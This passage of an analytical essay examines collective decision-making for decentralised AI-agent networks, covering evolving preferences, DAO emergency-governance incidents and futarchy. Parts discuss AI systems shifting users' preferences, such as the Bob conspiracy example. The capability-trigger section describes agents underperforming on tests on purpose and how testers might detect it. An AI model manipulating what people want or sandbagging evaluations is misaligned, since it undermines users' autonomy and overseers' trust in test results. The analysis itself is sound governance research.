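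The validator may instead regard its future enthusiasm as a corruption of its judgement. It will then value the second period at −3 as well and expect to lose 6 tokens if the agent runs. It can lose less by falsely claiming that the first period would cost it 10 tokens. The total for both periods then falls to −2, even with the later gain included, so the agent doesn't run. The validator pays the miner's loss of 2 tokens a period, or 4 tokens altogether.

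Bergemann and Välimäki's theorem holds for participants who add up their future satisfaction as they will feel it at the time. People who expect to learn something generally accept this way of counting, because they trust their better-informed future judgement. People who expect their values to change may not accept it, and then honesty can stop being their best strategy. The mechanism can't distinguish between the two groups, because the same type can represent either information or values.

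### A planner who knows how preferences will move

In the validator's case, everyone could foresee how the decision would change a participant. Parkes and Procaccia, in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, base a model of collective choice on such knowledge. The group's state is its preference profile, meaning every participant's current ranking of the options. After the group chooses an option, each participant moves to a new ranking with a probability that depends on the old ranking and the option chosen.

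A *policy* specifies which option to choose for every possible profile. It is an ordinary social choice function, except that the group uses it repeatedly and its decisions change the next profile. With three options and 100 participants, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles, or more than 10⁷⁷. Parkes and Procaccia make the problem manageable by assuming that there are only a few options and that participants fall into a few groups whose members respond to decisions in the same way. Their main example is MoveOn, an American campaigning organisation with millions of members. They imagine its staff sorting members into groups such as moderates and progressives, and estimating how each group reacts when the organisation takes up a cause.

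The designer also chooses a reward $R(s, a)$ for selecting option $a$ in profile $s$, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor like $\delta$. Nothing in this formula guarantees a respectable voting rule. If the designer gets a reward whenever a favourite option wins, the best policy is to choose that option every time, even when every participant prefers something else.

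Parkes and Procaccia respond by adding voting axioms as constraints. For example, the designer may have to choose any option that beats each of the others in a majority vote, and can maximise the reward only within that limit. They don't try to make voters vote honestly, since no reasonable voting rule can do so without payments. They also assume a fixed set of options, which they admit is a stronger assumption than a fixed set of participants. They suggest grouping specific proposals under lasting headings, such as efficiency or user interface. That might work for a familiar software project, but it is hard to choose a heading in advance for an ability that no agent has yet shown.

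### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60 of a network's 100 participants want to restrict its agents and 40 want openness. Restriction changes nobody's mind. A single period of openness would convert 30 of the 60, leaving 70 people in favour of openness, and after that nobody would change again. A planner scores one point for every participant who favours the policy in force, and discounts later points by $\gamma$ per period. Permanent restriction and permanent openness then score

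$$\frac{60}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad 40 + \frac{70\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ shows that openness scores higher when 40 + 30γ > 60, which means when γ is greater than 2/3.

If the discount factor γ is 0.5, restriction scores 120 points and openness 110. If γ is 0.9, openness scores 670 and restriction 600, so the planner overrides today's majority. One period later, 70 per cent of participants approve of the decision. Their approval is genuine, but it can't justify the decision by itself, because the decision produced it.

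More generally, let $s$ be the number who support the majority's policy today and $m$ the number who support the alternative. If adopting the alternative would raise its support to $M$, the planner overrides the majority when

$$\gamma > \frac{s-m}{M-m}.$$

If openness would convert all 60 opponents, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The planner needs less patience to impose a policy that converts more opponents. If the network's agents became more persuasive, the same planner might start overriding majorities it used to follow, without any change to its formula.

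Requiring the planner to follow the majority would prevent this, because restriction beats openness by 60 to 40. It would not help in the earlier vote on whether to publish, sell or retire a model, where no option beat all the others and the planner would be free to steer the outcome.

The planner's method of scoring comes from Boutilier and Procaccia's *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, which studies when such steering agrees with ordinary voting. They consider rules that choose the option closest to unanimous support, and show that each is the best long-run policy for some pattern of preference change. In the simplest pattern, everyone comes to prefer the winning option by the next period. Restriction would then score 60 in the first period and 100 in each later one, while openness would score 40 and then 100, so the planner should choose restriction, which the larger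 group prefers today.

The planner therefore has reason to override the majority only when the minority's policy would win over more people. If restriction won over just ten of its opponents, it too would have 70 supporters, and the planner would not choose openness, however patient it was. Small errors in predicting how people will react could reverse the decision. Boutilier and Procaccia warn that such predictions may be impossible to obtain.

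### When the planner overrules everyone

Counting satisfied people ignores how much they care. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, therefore give each participant a numerical utility for each option and ask what the planner's reward should look like. They impose four conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, it earns a higher reward.
- The comparison of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
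- Exchanging the utilities of two participants makes no difference.
- Nothing changes if all utilities grow by the same factor, or if one person's utilities all rise by the same amount.

Kulkarni and Neth show that a reward meets these conditions exactly when it ranks options by the participants' total utility at the time. With the usual discounting, the best policy maximises the discounted sum of these totals, or of some increasing function of them.

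Such a policy can choose an option that nobody currently prefers. Suppose keeping a reward formula gives every participant 2 units of utility per period, while replacing it gives everyone only 1 unit now but 4 in every later period. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, keeping the formula is worth 20 units per person and replacing it is worth 1 + 36 = 37. Kulkarni and Neth conclude that a long-run policy need not respect such a unanimous preference. Parkes and Procaccia disagree and think members would be outraged if their organisation chose something they all ranked lower.

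If the participants ranked the options only by this period's income, the planner has found a good investment, and they would probably agree once somebody explained it. If their ranking already took the future into account, then either they forecast it badly or the extra utility comes from a change in what they want. In the latter case, the planner is replacing their judgement with that of people they don't want to become.

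### Eight ways to judge the same change

The conflict between present and future judgement also arises when an AI system serves one person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. By his present standards, seeing one is worth −100, but it would turn him into a believer who values each later one at +100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

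Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a system can permanently change a person's preferences. If the changed person would be easier to satisfy on average, a system that adds up satisfaction in this way and plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to cause the change. Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimises only for the next click will offer clickbait, even if users later lose trust in it.

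Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system that can change preferences, and suggest their framework could extend to a group's combined preferences. The table applies the standards to the sixty and the forty, with restriction as the existing policy.

| Standard | Preferences used to judge each period | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those people hold in that period | Openness, if the planner is patient |
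| Final | Those people hold at the end | Openness |
| Initial | Those people hold today | Restriction |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have held under the existing policy | Restriction |
| Constrained real-time | Those people hold in that period, but the planner may not alter them | Restriction |
| Myopic | Those people hold in that period, ignoring later periods | Restriction |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
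| Unambiguous desirability | Every set that could arise must rate the policy at least as high as the existing one | Restriction |

Restriction wins under five of the eight standards, but under three of those five it wins only because it is the existing policy. If the network had just become open by accident, before anyone had changed their mind, the same 60 people would still want restriction. But the constrained standard and unambiguous desirability would favour openness, and so would natural shifts if the planner were reasonably patient.

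All three standards depend on a baseline of inaction, which is hard to define when the agents change by themselves. When the ten agents became a hundred, "doing nothing" could have meant leaving the text of the spending rule unchanged or leaving the amount at risk unchanged. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be difficult to define, and advise extra caution where it is.

Relying on people's current preferences requires no such baseline, but it can lock people into those preferences. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and reconvert him if he recovered. Relying on current preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that served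 his ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

Carroll and colleagues find that every standard either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system may have to do nothing. Their cases are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers fit a version of Bob's story in which the influence seems welcome. If the story were about difficult music that he would come to love, rather than conspiracy theories, many people would side with the later Bob. So one can't always tell from the numbers alone which standard is right.

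### Whose preferences should count

Defenders of present preferences can argue that only today's participants can consent, and that a planner who answers to the people it is about to create could justify almost anything. But people's present preferences may include limits on their own future choices. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. A network would face the same difficulty if its members banned self-copying agents for five years and wanted to lift the ban after two.

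Later preferences are often based on experience. Participants who have spent a year with open agents know things that the original 60 could only guess. But people also adapt to what they have. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. After years of restriction, participants may say they are content because they have stopped imagining anything else, in which case their contentment is weak evidence for the restriction.

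Another approach is to give weight to both present and later preferences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, whose differing utilities a decision should combine. Suppose later preferences get a weight of $w$ and present ones get $1 - w$. Openness then scores $40(1 - w) + 70w$. If the people who would exist after openness also judge restriction, restriction scores $60(1 - w) + 30w$, and openness scores higher when $w$ is more than 1/3. But under restriction nobody would change, so those people would never exist. If only people who will actually exist may judge a policy, restriction scores 60 whatever the weight, and openness scores higher only when $w$ is more than 2/3. When $w$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the choice therefore depends on whether merely possible preferences count.

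Others would use *informed* preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully. This works well when an agent has misled voters. But a network can't poll hypothetical people, so somebody has to say what they would want. Carroll and colleagues count informed preferences among the privileged standards that require a moral choice. A network could get closer to these preferences by letting a sample of participants question both sides before they vote, but their conclusions would still depend on who selected the evidence.

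Recent work draws the distinction between good and bad changes more explicitly but has not settled it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements when those judgements shift. It suggests giving some answers more weight if people have legitimately changed their minds, and using noise-tolerant methods if their answers vary at random. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing what caused the shift. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that expressed preferences cannot reveal the cause, because a system can satisfy them either by respecting people or by shaping what they want.

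New voting designs often don't account for changing preferences. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) develops rules that adapt as votes arrive, but its model assumes that voters have fixed preferences and vote at most once. It cites the Security Council elections of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, in which the weight of late votes falls steadily to zero by the deadline. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) does let people's rankings change as they influence one another. A model of how opinions spread could help a network predict a change like the one from 40 supporters to 70, but the members would still have to decide whether to respect the change.

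### Evidence that could separate learning from influence

A network could begin by asking about facts and values separately. Before a trial of openness, each participant would state how many harmful incidents it expected in a quarter and how many it would tolerate. Suppose a supporter of restriction expected 20 and would tolerate 10. If it later expects 5 and still tolerates 10, its beliefs have changed, and the network can check them against the incident record. If it still expects 20 but now tolerates 30, its values have changed. The network could also separate facts from values by having participants vote on aims and using markets to forecast results.

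Changed beliefs may still come from one-sided reports, so the network also needs to know what caused them. Carroll and colleagues say a system has influenced someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. A network could estimate this by withholding the agents' messages from a random half of the participants. If 15 of 30 restriction supporters who got the messages changed sides, and only three of 30 who didn't get them did, the messages probably account for about 12 of the 15 changes.

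This comparison identifies a cause of the change but doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs among the things a system can alter, so their definition counts even an honest lesson as influence. The network could follow up by correcting any false claims and telling the converts how the agents had selected the evidence. A change that depended on false or selective evidence should then weaken, but a change in values might persist even if its origin was dubious.

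Another clue is whether the change was predictable. People who learn consistently can't predict which way they will revise an estimate, because if they expected tomorrow's evidence to raise it, they would raise it today. The validator knew in advance that its valuation would rise from −3 to 4, so it can't have been expecting merely to learn.

The test for predictable shifts has to use the strength of people's opinions rather than their votes, because votes can shift predictably even when everyone is learning. Suppose 60 people each value openness at −1. If 30 of them move to +1 and the other 30 to −3, half now favour openness, but the average is still −1. Outsiders may also be able to predict what others will learn. For example, a developer who knows that an agent is safe can expect sceptics to come round without any manipulation. A predictable shift is therefore a reason to investigate,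 but it doesn't prove that anything improper happened.

Voting records may also eventually help show whether earlier decisions changed what people wanted. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) proves that when choices alter later preferences, they can produce patterns that are impossible if preferences change independently of past choices. Finding such a pattern in a voting record would be evidence that earlier decisions had changed preferences. But many records would fit both explanations, and most token holders vote too rarely to leave much of a record.

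The most practical test may be to ask participants beforehand what would change their minds. If a supporter of restriction writes that fewer than five incidents in a quarter would persuade it, and an independent audit then finds three, its new vote meets a standard it set before the agents could influence its views. If it switches after 12 incidents, the other participants have a reason to ask why and perhaps to hold a second vote. This test works only for decisions that participants can reverse, so it can't guide the release of a model. It also takes at least a quarter, and the agents may have changed again by then.

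## Whether decisions can keep pace with capabilities

A three-month trial is only useful if the agents at the end still resemble those at the beginning, which depends on how fast AI systems improve. To act on the results, participants also have to agree on a response and put it into effect while the results still apply.

### How much changes between reviews

Task length is a convenient measure of ability. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. If it doubles every $d$ months, then over $T$ months it grows by a factor of

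$$2^{T/d}.$$

If the length of the tasks that AI agents can manage doubles every four months, an agent that can manage two-hour tasks when members adopt a rule can manage 16-hour tasks a year later, an eightfold increase. If members review the rule every 60 days, the increase between reviews is only about 1.4-fold. Any estimate of the doubling time could turn out to be wrong when the next generation of models arrives, so the table includes slower rates.

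| Doubling time | Growth in 60 days | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 12 months | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 2-fold |

Voting takes up little of this time. Bittensor's planned procedure would take at most nine days. At the fastest rate in the table, task length grows by about 5 per cent in that time. Most of the delay comes before anyone submits a proposal. Bittensor's plan would replace the reviewers every 60 days but would not require anyone to re-examine the rules.

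These figures measure exposure, meaning how far the agents have moved from the ones members had in mind when they voted, not how dangerous the agents are. Growth from 15 minutes to 30 might let an agent launch a copy of itself, while growth from eight hours to 16 might add nothing harmful. An agent with no access to money can't spend any, however long it can work. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time is useless to an operator who needs reliable bookkeeping, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 99.9 per cent of the time.

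### Why a network may not follow the frontier

The most advanced AI companies have far more computing power than a network of volunteers, so the network may not progress at the same rate. Subnet 3's March 2026 model roughly matched one Meta had released 32 months earlier, though one run isn't enough to conclude that decentralised training will always be that far behind.

A network can also use models it didn't train. If a developer publishes a model that took months to build, a subnet can download it and give its agents the new capabilities within a day. If the agents rent a commercial model over the internet, they improve whenever the supplier updates it. Progress therefore comes in jumps, and an average growth rate is a poor guide to when the next jump will arrive.

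If a network is always a year behind the best systems, the length of the tasks its agents can complete still doubles every four months, but the lag gives members warning. If agents elsewhere begin copying themselves, members have about a year to write a rule about it. They lose this advantage if the lag shrinks, or if the developers who first saw the behaviour don't disclose it.

Capabilities therefore grow slowly enough for a vote, provided somebody monitors them and makes a proposal, but an attack or a faulty upgrade may not leave time for one. Token-governed financial projects have had both, and their members have found that the same procedure can be too slow for one emergency and too fast for another.

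### Compound's nine days

The lending service Compound rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021, it adopted an upgrade, Proposal 62, that was meant to change how these rewards were divided between lenders and borrowers. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that, within hours of the upgrade taking effect, some users could claim far too much COMP. Deposits were safe, but the reward fund was losing COMP.

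When a fault in Proposal 62 caused the DeFi protocol Compound to leak rewards, nobody had the authority to stop it. Every change had to pass through review, a vote and a timelock, and any repair would take at least seven days, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. Compound's developers had designed this procedure to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through, but it failed to catch the fault and then delayed the repair.

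CoinMarketCap reports figures from Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, that put the amount exposed at about 490,000 COMP, worth some $150 million. By 3 October users had taken 354,000 of these tokens and returned 117,000, for a net loss of about $74 million. Even if the vote had taken four days instead of a week, it would have come too late for 72 per cent of the exposed tokens. To save most of the money, someone would have needed the power to pause the payments within hours.

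The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the fault appeared. Compound records 1,037,107 votes in favour and none against, so the wait wasn't needed to settle a disagreement, but it may have led to a better repair. An earlier proposal would have switched off rewards for everyone, while the final one let unaffected users keep collecting them and didn't disrupt other services built on Compound.

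### Beanstalk's single transaction

While members waited for the repair, Tally, which publishes a newsletter on token governance, discussed two remedies: an emergency power outside the normal procedure, and a fast-track vote with a much shorter delay and, to compensate, a higher approval threshold.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, had a fast track that let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves, then waited 24 hours. On 17 April 2022 the attacker took out a flash loan, a loan taken and repaid within a single transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at more than a billion dollars.

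An attacker deposited borrowed money in Beanstalk to get voting power, approved a proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loan, all in one step. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

The two-thirds threshold gave no protection because Beanstalk's software counted voting power at the moment of the vote. If it had counted each member's holdings from before the proposal appeared, a loan that lasted one transaction would have given the attacker no votes. Beanstalk's project leads admitted this fault, according to The Paypers. Beanstalk's auditor said it had not checked the code the attacker exploited, but the developers disputed this in Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

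The timing of the delay mattered as much as its length. Members had 24 hours to read the proposal, but it hadn't yet won significant support and apparently nobody was alarmed. Approval and execution then happened together. A 24-hour timelock after approval would have given everyone a day to see that the proposal had passed and respond.

A network can have a quick way to stop payments without having a quick way to make them. Compound needed only the former, since an emergency procedure that could pause payments and do nothing else would have stopped its leak. The same procedure would have been no use to a thief at Beanstalk, which offered a quick way to make payments.

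### The price of being slow

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, compare emergency procedures across blockchain finance. Of 705 recorded losses between 2016 and 2026, they identify 601 as technical attacks that an emergency power could in principle have contained. These attacks caused $9.6 billion in losses, about 80 per cent of it in fewer than 50 incidents. They could verify the timing and outcome of 52 interventions.

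| Who acted | Cases | Usual time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38 per cent |
| A council with limited powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54 per cent |
| A general vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88 per cent |

General votes look more successful than they were, because in several of those cases a smaller group had already frozen the money and the vote only decided what to do with it. The difference between councils and key-holders could easily be due to chance, since there were only nine council cases.

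Elem and Talmon also propose a formula for choosing a procedure. Let $C$ be the standing cost of concentrating power, which users bear even if no emergency ever happens, because they trust the system less. Let $p_h$ be the chance of an incident of type $h$, $D_h$ the damage it does per hour, $T$ the time the procedure takes to contain it, and $B$ the disruption to everyone else. The expected cost is

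$$C + \sum_h p_h\,(T D_h + B).$$

Suppose a network has a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that drains 200,000 tokens an hour. Key-holders who stop it in half an hour limit the loss to 100,000 tokens, a council that needs 75 minutes limits it to 250,000, and a three-day vote allows a loss of 14.4 million. The expected annual losses are therefore 10,000, 25,000 and 1.44 million tokens. The council saves 1.415 million tokens a year compared with a vote, but key-holders save only another 15,000. The council is the better choice if members would distrust the key-holders even slightly more than the council.

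The formula helps organise the decision, but nobody can observe $C$ directly, as Elem and Talmon accept. It also leaves out false alarms, which are likely to be more common when a few people have to decide in minutes. Beanstalk's attacker needed only one transaction, so even the fastest key-holders would have been too late unless they had acted in the 24 hours before it.

### Nine signatures

Arbitrum, a blockchain that settles its accounts on Ethereum, has a Security Council of 12 people, any nine of whom can change its core code immediately. In April 2026 someone stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service, and moved part of it to Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether there, worth about $71 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

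The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council took stolen money out of a thief's control. The council added a function to one of Arbitrum's contracts that let it send a transaction as though it were the thief. It used the function to move the money to an address from which only a vote of Arbitrum's members can release it, then restored the original code.

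Many members who replied to the notice were grateful. They argued that the money would have been gone before any vote could finish, that the council had disclosed what it did, and that the members would still decide where the money went. One respondent, Robby Greenfield, contrasted the council's response with that of the lending service Aave, which he said could not adjust its risk settings in time during the same incident.

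Greenfield also approved of the freeze but pointed out that the same method could be used on anyone, not only thieves. Nine people had shown that they could act in the name of any address. Others asked when the council may do this, who may request it, and whether the authorities had asked for it this time. They could find no published criteria. If the council had frozen an honest user's money by mistake, that user would have had to win a vote to get it back.

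Such a vote is slow. In May, 90.96 per cent of votes backed releasing the money to a fund for the victims, as The Block reported in *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless calculated that a binding vote and its waiting periods would take another 35 days. By then a court had also barred the transfer, because people with unpaid judgments against North Korea, the suspected thief, claimed the money. Arbitrum's members had exposed themselves to such claims by taking control of the funds.

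The council used its emergency powers again within seven months. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that on 30 October the council moved assets taken from the exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million tokens supported returning them, above the quorum of 150 million. This repeated use of an exceptional measure makes the request for written criteria more pressing.

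Councils aren't always fast. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an upgrade that the council completed about two hours after the foundation raised the alarm. Another upgrade, in May 2026, took about 66 hours, according to the Arbitrum Foundation. No money was at risk in either case, so the council may have taken longer over the second because it was being careful rather than because people were hard to reach.

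A council for an AI network could stop payments to an agent or revoke its permission to spend, but neither a council nor a vote could recall a published model. Its members would also need different expertise from that needed to handle thefts, because a dangerous new ability may take longer to notice than a theft, which is usually obvious within hours.

### A limit that depends on a test

Members can avoid both a slow vote and a powerful council by agreeing in advance what will happen when the agents improve. For example, they could decide that the daily spending limit will fall from 1,000 tokens to 200 as soon as an evaluation shows that agents can complete eight-hour tasks. The limit would then change without another vote.

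Some triggers are easy to automate. Software can count the agents on a network's ledger and divide a total spending limit among them. Lido's veto already works this way, lengthening a delay as objectors deposit more. But an agent's abilities aren't recorded on any ledger, so triggers based on them are harder to automate. Elem and Talmon describe the same division in constitutional law, between emergencies that anyone can detect by an agreed threshold and emergencies that an institution has to declare.

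Somebody must run the test and report the score. The agent's developer knows the agent best but gains from a favourable result. Validators may own tokens whose price would fall if the limit were tightened, while a rival developer would welcome a tighter one. Outside evaluators have less at stake, but they could restrain the network without a vote, much like the assessors who set the safety ceiling in Chandra and colleagues' scheme.

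Using several testers reduces the risk of a dishonest result. Suppose each tester independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. A network that picks one at random gets a dishonest result up to 10 per cent of the time. If it picks three and uses the middle score, at least two must be corrupt to control the outcome, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. Testers who all work for the same clients are unlikely to be independent, so the 3 per cent figure may not apply to them.

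An agent can also set off the trigger by luck. Suppose the evaluation has 100 tasks, the limit tightens at 50 successes, and an agent's true success rate is 45 per cent. The agent will reach 50 about 18 per cent of the time. With a fresh test every quarter, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year is about 55 per cent. Using 400 tasks and keeping the threshold at half reduces that yearly chance to about 10 per cent, but costs four times as much.

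If a high score tightens an agent's limit, its developer benefits when the agent fails on purpose. Where a high score on a safety test loosens the limit, the developer benefits from training the agent on the test questions. To prevent such training, testers can keep the questions secret until after the test, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them beforehand to prove that nobody changed them later. Deliberate failure is harder to prevent, but testers can check for it by comparing the score with the agent's paid work. An agent that fails four-hour tasks in the test but completes them for customers is performing below its ability in the test.

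A test also wears out. Once agents complete nearly every task, further progress doesn't show in the score. If the longest tasks in an evaluation take $M$ hours and the agents can manage $m$ hours today, they will reach the top in about

$$d \log_2 \frac{M}{m}$$

months. With eight-hour tasks, agents at one hour and a doubling time of four months, that is a year. A threshold set above the top of the scale would never be crossed at all, and the limit would stay loose however capable the agents became. The agreement should therefore state that a near-perfect score counts as crossing the threshold, and that permissions lapse if nobody supplies a harder test by a certain date.

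Elem and Talmon recommend that emergency powers expire only after the code has met a stated security standard. They describe how Balancer, a trading service, gave some of its pools of assets an emergency pause that expired after a fixed period. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose period had ended before anyone found the flaw.

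Automatic restrictions can outlive their purpose too. If loosening a limit requires a vote, a minority that prefers the tighter limit may be able to keep it by denying the vote a quorum. A restriction that expires after 60 days unless a new test confirms it would avoid that problem, but the testers would then decide whether it continues.

### Voting on aims and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a more ambitious way to adapt without a new vote on each policy. Participants vote on what they want to achieve and how to measure it, and prediction markets determine which policy to follow.

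Suppose members choose a measure of success that runs from 0 to 100 and covers the next six months. Someone proposes raising the agents' spending limit. Traders can buy one contract that applies only if the network raises the limit and another that applies only if it doesn't. Each pays out the eventual score in tokens. If the first trades at 62 and the second at 55, the network raises the limit, cancels all trades in the second contract and refunds the traders. A trader who expects a score of 70 with the higher limit will buy the first contract at 62, hoping to gain 8 tokens, and such purchases push its price towards 70. People with good information therefore have a reason to act on it, and they don't have to persuade an inattentive majority.

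Someone still has to set the objective. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people may end up choosing the objective and how to measure it, even if members approve the choice in a routine vote.

The prices can also mislead. A contract that applies only if the limit rises shows what traders expect *when* it rises, which may differ from what raising it would *cause*. Suppose demand for the network's work will be strong or weak with equal probability. Income will be 100 if it is strong and 60 if it is weak, and a higher spending limit would reduce it by 5 in either case. The people who make the final decision can see demand coming, and they raise the limit 90 per cent of the time when demand is strong but only 10 per cent of the time when it is weak. Expected income is then

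$$0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 55 = 91$$

if they raise the limit, and

$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 60 = 64$$

if they don't. Traders who price the contracts correctly make the harmful policy look better by 27.

The gap narrows if prices alone determine the decision, but it can persist because news that arrives before trading closes may affect both the prices and the later result. A network could remove the gap by occasionally choosing a policy at random and paying out only on those occasions. If it did so 5 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of bets would be refunded, and few traders might take part. A responsible network also could not decide at random whether to publish a dangerous model.

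Traders may also profit by steering the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader with no interest in the outcome can gain by bringing about the worse choice. Suppose policy A would score 60 and its contract trades at 30, while policy B would score 70 and trades at 65. An informed trader who corrects both prices earns at most 5 per contract on B, because the network chooses B and refunds every trade in A. The trader can earn more by buying A until its price is just under 60 and selling B until its price is lower than A's. The network then chooses A and refunds the sales of B, and the trader gains up to 30 per contract on A. Other traders could buy B back up, but only if they notice before the decision is made.

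MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain, makes decisions using conditional markets in its own token. It adopts a proposal if the token trades sufficiently higher in the market that assumes adoption than in the market that assumes rejection. These prices are available immediately, so the project avoids a long wait for results. But the token's later performance can't show whether a rejected proposal would have done better, so a rising price is weak evidence that the method works. An AI network that used this measure would also have no reason to count harm to people who don't hold its token.

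Such markets are poorly suited to judging the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a contract pays 100 tokens if no serious breach occurs. It might trade at 99.9 under a cautious policy and 99.5 under a reckless one. A breach is five times as likely under the reckless policy, but the difference in price could be smaller than the trading costs.

### Optimism's forecasters

In 2025 Optimism tried a form of futarchy alongside its usual Grants Council. Each method chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets that users deposited on Optimism's family of blockchains over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

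Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters and the council chose two of the same projects. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more among the forecasters' choices than among the council's, but most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The forecasters' choices included the two best performers and the worst.

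The forecasters were far less successful at predicting amounts. Their forecasts for the five winners totalled about $239 million, which was roughly $200 million too high. Play money may explain part of this, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating, and supporters of a project could raise its forecast to win it a grant. The forecasters' favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but gained nothing. People had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool with deposits of the token it issues, and only the former counted.

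A forum member objected that the council was a poor comparison because it had been given little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect applications as it normally does. The same critic suggested comparing the forecasters with a random selection, which would be a fairer test of whether they knew anything.

The trial also ranked projects by how much they were expected to grow if they received a grant, which favours projects that would have grown anyway. A project that would grow by $50 million with a grant and $48 million without one ranks above a project that would grow by $20 million with a grant and $5 million without, even though the grant adds only $2 million to the first project's growth and $15 million to the second's. In a follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cut-off,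 where the forecasts were almost identical. The grants seemed to increase deposits at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for each project's earlier growth.

On this evidence, forecasters may be about as good as a committee at picking projects that will grow. The trial provides little evidence about whether they can identify policies that *cause* a good result, which an AI network would want them to do. If the agents' task length doubled every four months, it would also have grown about 1.6-fold before the organisers learned how the forecasts had turned out.

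### Records that would settle the matter

The missing evidence would mostly be simple to collect. For every decision, a network could record when someone first had good reason to suspect a problem, when a proposal appeared, when the decision was made and when it took effect. Elem and Talmon measure the time from a credible alert to containment. Their measure leaves out the period before the alert, which is probably the longest for a slow change such as a growing number of agents.

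Networks should also record errors, including pauses that proved needless. A collection of attacks won't include these pauses, because a false alarm involves no attack. Networks would have to log every alarm and have someone with no stake in the answer judge it later. They should also record each capability test result alongside the agent's actual work, so that members could see how often a threshold moved at the right time.

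The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a network randomly assigned minor, reversible changes to a one-day or seven-day delay and counted how many faulty ones took effect. Suppose faulty changes took effect in 4 per cent of cases with the shorter delay and 2 per cent with the longer one. The network would need about 1,140 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. At 40 changes a quarter, the experiment would take about 14 years, and the agents would have changed greatly long before it ended. To get an answer in time, networks would have to pool their records, and they would first have to agree on what counts as a fault.

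## Whether AI systems can represent voters or influence them

Much of the delay in collective decisions comes from people having too little time to watch the agents and read the proposals. AI representatives could do both for them. A program can read 40 proposals a quarter as easily as one, and vote on each within minutes. In a short review such as the one Bittensor plans, a representative that had been given its owner's objection could submit it before the deadline.

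A personal agent can also follow the wishes of a single owner, whereas a human delegate has to cast the votes of thousands of people who want different things. In principle, holders could then avoid the work of voting without handing their power to a few people.

### Fixed rules, AI players and a human jury

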